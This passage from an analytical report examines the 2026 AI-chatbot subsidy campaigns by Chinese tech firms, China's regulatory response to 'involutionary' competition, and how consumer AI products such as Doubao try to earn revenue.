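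Lau had reason to reassure investors, but Tencent was investing heavily. It spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on Yuanbao and its AI model, Hunyuan, and planned to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026. By the middle of that year it had spent 19.3 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*. The 1 billion yuan in red packets was a small part of this spending. Lau said that earnings from Tencent's other businesses would pay for the investment and that revenue would follow once people used the products.

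### The precedent of mobile payment

Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff he wanted Yuanbao to repeat the success of WeChat's red packets, according to Pekingnology. Tencent's share of China's mobile payment market rose from 4 percent before its first red packet campaign in 2014 to 10 percent a year later, according to *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year* (Girault, 2015). The whole market grew about sixfold in 2014, so Tencent's payments must have grown roughly fifteenfold (6 × 10 ÷ 4). Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared the campaign to the attack on Pearl Harbor, although Alipay still had 82.6 percent of the market.

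In 2015 Tencent took the campaign to the Spring Festival Gala. WeChat users shook their phones 11 billion times during the show for a share of 500 million yuan in cash and coupons, according to TechNode (2015). A rumour that people linked 200 million bank accounts to WeChat that holiday is much less reliable, because WeChat denied releasing the figure.

WeChat users kept sending red packets after the giveaways ended. Over six days in 2017, they sent one another 47 billion packets, according to IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018*. The red packets had made Tencent a serious competitor in payments, but IMD still described Alipay as the country's dominant payment platform.

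Chatbots lack two of the advantages that made WeChat's red packets work. Sun (2026), in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway*, points out that linking a bank card was a one-time obstacle, and that people who had done so stayed because their friends used WeChat too. Sending a red packet also gives the recipient a reason to set up the service. A chatbot's answers are no better when the user's friends have the same app, and trying a rival takes a minute.

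Sun goes further and argues that only the most intelligent model can keep its users, and that money spent on red packets is therefore wasted. This claim is too strong. Yuanbao ran partly on DeepSeek's models, so a gap in intelligence can't easily explain why DeepSeek had several times as many users in late 2025. Sun also imagines disappointed users leaving for Gemini or Claude, which are not available in China.

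The comparison works better for shopping. Tian Feng told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the red packets were meant to get people to connect their digital wallets to an AI agent, so that later purchases would go smoothly. But most people in China already had a digital wallet by 2026. Connecting it to Qwen saved them far less trouble than setting up mobile payment had in 2014, and they could connect it to another agent too.

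### Ordered, encouraged or merely consistent

A campaign can help a government reach its goals without being a response to them. The table separates three possibilities.

| Relation to policy | What would show it | What is known about the 2026 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | An instruction, a user quota or a contract | No known example |
| Encouraged | Official support for such apps, or help in promoting them | The State Council backed AI assistants, and state television featured Doubao |
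| Merely consistent | Signs that the companies would have spent the money anyway | Similar campaigns in 2014 and 2015, and commercial reasons given to investors |

The strongest evidence of state encouragement is the Spring Festival gala. On December 28, 2025, the state broadcaster, China Media Group, named ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, as the show's exclusive AI cloud partner (Zhang and Xing, 2025, *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for China’s 2026 Spring Festival*). Doubao's software translated lyrics during the broadcast. Alibaba's Qwen was the exclusive sponsor of four provincial galas, where it appeared as an "AI actor" and ordered takeaway in a sketch.

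The broadcaster could have refused to feature a product the leadership disliked, so its choice indicates approval. But it featured WeChat's red packets in the same way in 2015, ten years before AI Plus, and a show with more than 300 million viewers would attract any advertiser.

An office of Shanghai's Xuhui district agreed by contract to produce the *2026 China AI Gala* with China Media Group. The contract lists promoting the AI Plus policy as one of the show's purposes, and the hosts included the national internet regulator and the Shanghai government. No comparable agreement is known for the Spring Festival giveaways.

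State media were divided about the campaigns. China Daily linked them to both the government's drive to raise consumer spending and the companies' search for a business model. Economic Daily's *The battle for AI entrance is just superficial* (February 12, 2026) was less enthusiastic, arguing that the industry should pay more attention to whether the demand was real and that the test would come after the subsidies ended.

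Alibaba and Tencent explained their AI spending to investors in terms of users, transactions and returns. This is only weak evidence against a policy motive, because investors want to hear about returns and a company might give officials a different explanation. The earlier campaigns are better evidence, because the two companies had fought over payment customers in much the same way when there was no AI policy to serve.

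### The regulator's talks of February 13

The State Administration for Market Regulation met seven companies on February 13 and published a statement the next day. The companies were Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the regulator required them to comply strictly with four laws, on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. They also had to strengthen their internal checks, take responsibility for their conduct and make their promotions comply with the rules. The regulator told them to eliminate what Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026) translates as "involutionary" competition.

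In Cheng's account, the statement does not mention AI, set a limit on subsidies or announce a penalty. The Wire China treats the talks as a response to the AI giveaways, but *China regulatory update* (2026), by the law firm CMS, says only that they "may have been related". The list of companies suggests that the regulator had more than one concern. JD.com and Meituan had been in a price war with Alibaba over food delivery, but were not among the four companies running the big AI campaigns. Baidu and Tencent, which were not the main rivals in that war, were giving away money through AI apps. Taobao Flash Sale was involved in the price war and also handled the tea orders for Qwen's campaign.

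The food delivery war helps explain why officials were worried. In July 2025 Taobao Flash Sale began a subsidy campaign worth 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode (2025). That was about six times the estimated cost of all the AI promotions over the 2026 holiday. The regulator called in delivery companies in May and July 2025, so Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) counts the February talks as the regulator's third intervention in a year. Alibaba was offering milk tea for 0.01 yuan six months after Taobao and three other platforms promised to avoid selling goods and services far below cost, a promise reported in *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting* (Cheng, 2025).

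On the day of the talks, the regulator also issued antitrust guidelines for online platforms. They list selling below cost as one of eight high-risk practices, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026). The guidelines are meant to help companies comply with the existing antitrust law, which treats selling below cost as an abuse when a dominant company does it without good reason. Qwen was well behind Doubao, so its cheap tea would have been hard to challenge under that rule.

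The campaigns continued after the talks. Four days later, Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions, according to Caixin Global, and Baidu's offer ran until March 12. The companies were not necessarily defying the regulator, which had told them to bring their promotions into line, not to stop them.

CMS reports no fine from the February talks. In April, by contrast, the regulator fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for food safety failures. Officials were still policing promotions in June, but that month they targeted shopping discounts rather than AI apps. Beijing's city regulator called in five shopping platforms, including Taobao and Douyin, and demanded changes to their promotions for a mid-year sale, according to *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign* (Lu, 2026).

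### Why officials might want AI use but not subsidies

Involution can arise even when every company acts sensibly. Suppose two companies split a market of 100 million users equally, and each user is worth 30 yuan in profit. Either company can spend 1 billion yuan on gifts. If only one does, it wins 40 million users from the other. If both do, neither gains users. The table shows one company's profit after paying for any gifts.

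| | Rival gives nothing | Rival gives gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives nothing | 1.5 billion yuan | 0.3 billion yuan |
| Company gives gifts | 1.7 billion yuan | 0.5 billion yuan |

Each company earns 0.2 billion yuan more by giving gifts, whatever its rival does. Both therefore give them, and each earns 0.5 billion yuan instead of the 1.5 billion it would earn if neither did. A company that stopped alone would earn even less, which is why a regulator might step in.

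A government that wants people to use AI could still dislike this outcome. Companies that lose profits in a price war have less to spend on research and computing power. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can't match the gifts of Alibaba or Tencent, even if their models are as good. The Wire China adds that officials feared low and falling prices, which would work against the government's wish for stronger domestic demand. Officials may also have doubted that claiming free tea through an AI app was the kind of AI use they wanted.

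The companies' defenders reply that subsidies are an ordinary cost of entering a market. Qwen's app was only a few months old and Doubao had a head start of more than two years, so a ban on gifts would have protected Doubao. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told Michigan Public that the renewed competition was good for innovation. He credits the earlier contest between Alipay and WeChat Pay with speeding up the growth of Chinese e-commerce.

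Subsidies pay off for the industry only if they bring in enough new customers. In the example above, if both companies give gifts and share the newcomers equally, they need about 67 million newcomers to do as well as if neither had given anything. The mobile payment campaigns reached many people who had never paid by phone. In 2026, most of the people who came for the offers had probably used AI already, so the regulator's worry is more reasonable than it would have been in 2014. The regulator's approach also left room for both goals, since companies could still promote AI within the law.

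### Who pays for consumer AI

Chan told The Wire China that Chinese AI companies will "have to really start to make revenue" to cover their costs. Martin Lau told investors that Chinese consumers, unlike Americans, are not easily persuaded to pay for subscriptions.

Doubao is the clearest example. In the first half of 2026 it had more than 200 million daily users but earned less than 1 million yuan a day, or less than 0.005 yuan per user, mostly from shopping commissions, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. The computing to run the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day. *字节开始跟你算账了* (黄, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of 130 to 240 million yuan a day, possibly because it includes business customers' use of ByteDance's models.

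ByteDance listed prices for a paid version of Doubao in May and launched it on June 24, at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month. Basic use remained free. Baidu had begun charging for a version of Ernie in November 2023 and withdrew its paid plan in April 2025, according to 路's *豆包收费背后* (2026), though AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China’s largest AI chatbot* (2026) calls Doubao's the first paid subscription from a major Chinese chatbot.

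The tracker AICPB found that Doubao lost 6.1 million monthly users in May, after prices for its paid plan appeared. AICPB's founder concluded that Doubao may have started charging too early, according to 中财网's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026). The fall was only 1.8 percent, and QuestMobile's figures show no lasting damage, with Doubao's user count rising from 345 million in March to 419 million in September.

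ByteDance has not disclosed how many people pay for Doubao. Morgan Stanley's estimates of subscription revenue, quoted by 路, range from $101 million to $1.5 billion a year, depending on how many users Doubao has and whether 0.3 or 3 percent of them subscribe. Both figures equal a little under $100 per subscriber, about the price of the cheapest annual plan. If computing costs 30 million yuan a day, or about $1.6 billion a year, even the highest revenue estimate would not quite cover it.

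The early subscribers 路 interviewed judged the price by what they earned from the product. An e-commerce worker paid 200 yuan a month and estimated that Doubao brought her at least 2,000 yuan in extra income. A chemistry teacher found the cheapest plan useful for designing virtual experiments but still thought it was expensive. Many of Doubao's users are students or older people who would not earn extra income from it. 黄 reports that Chinese users would pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, less than the price of the cheapest plan.

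Businesses are more willing to pay. ByteDance was earning about $4 billion a year from AI by July 2026, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal put the annual revenue of ByteDance's video model Seedance at about $2 billion, mostly from business customers, and reported that this revenue nearly covered Doubao's computing costs.

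In the second half of the year, the companies turned towards office software. ByteDance launched Doubao Work in August as part of this shift, which followed an expensive contest for consumers, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. In September, ByteDance was cutting a Doubao team of about 50 people by roughly half, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

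By November, Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and, based on a single week's sales, annualised revenue of over $500 million, according to Yicai's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. That is about $50 a year for each daily user, compared with less than 30 cents for Doubao before it introduced subscriptions.
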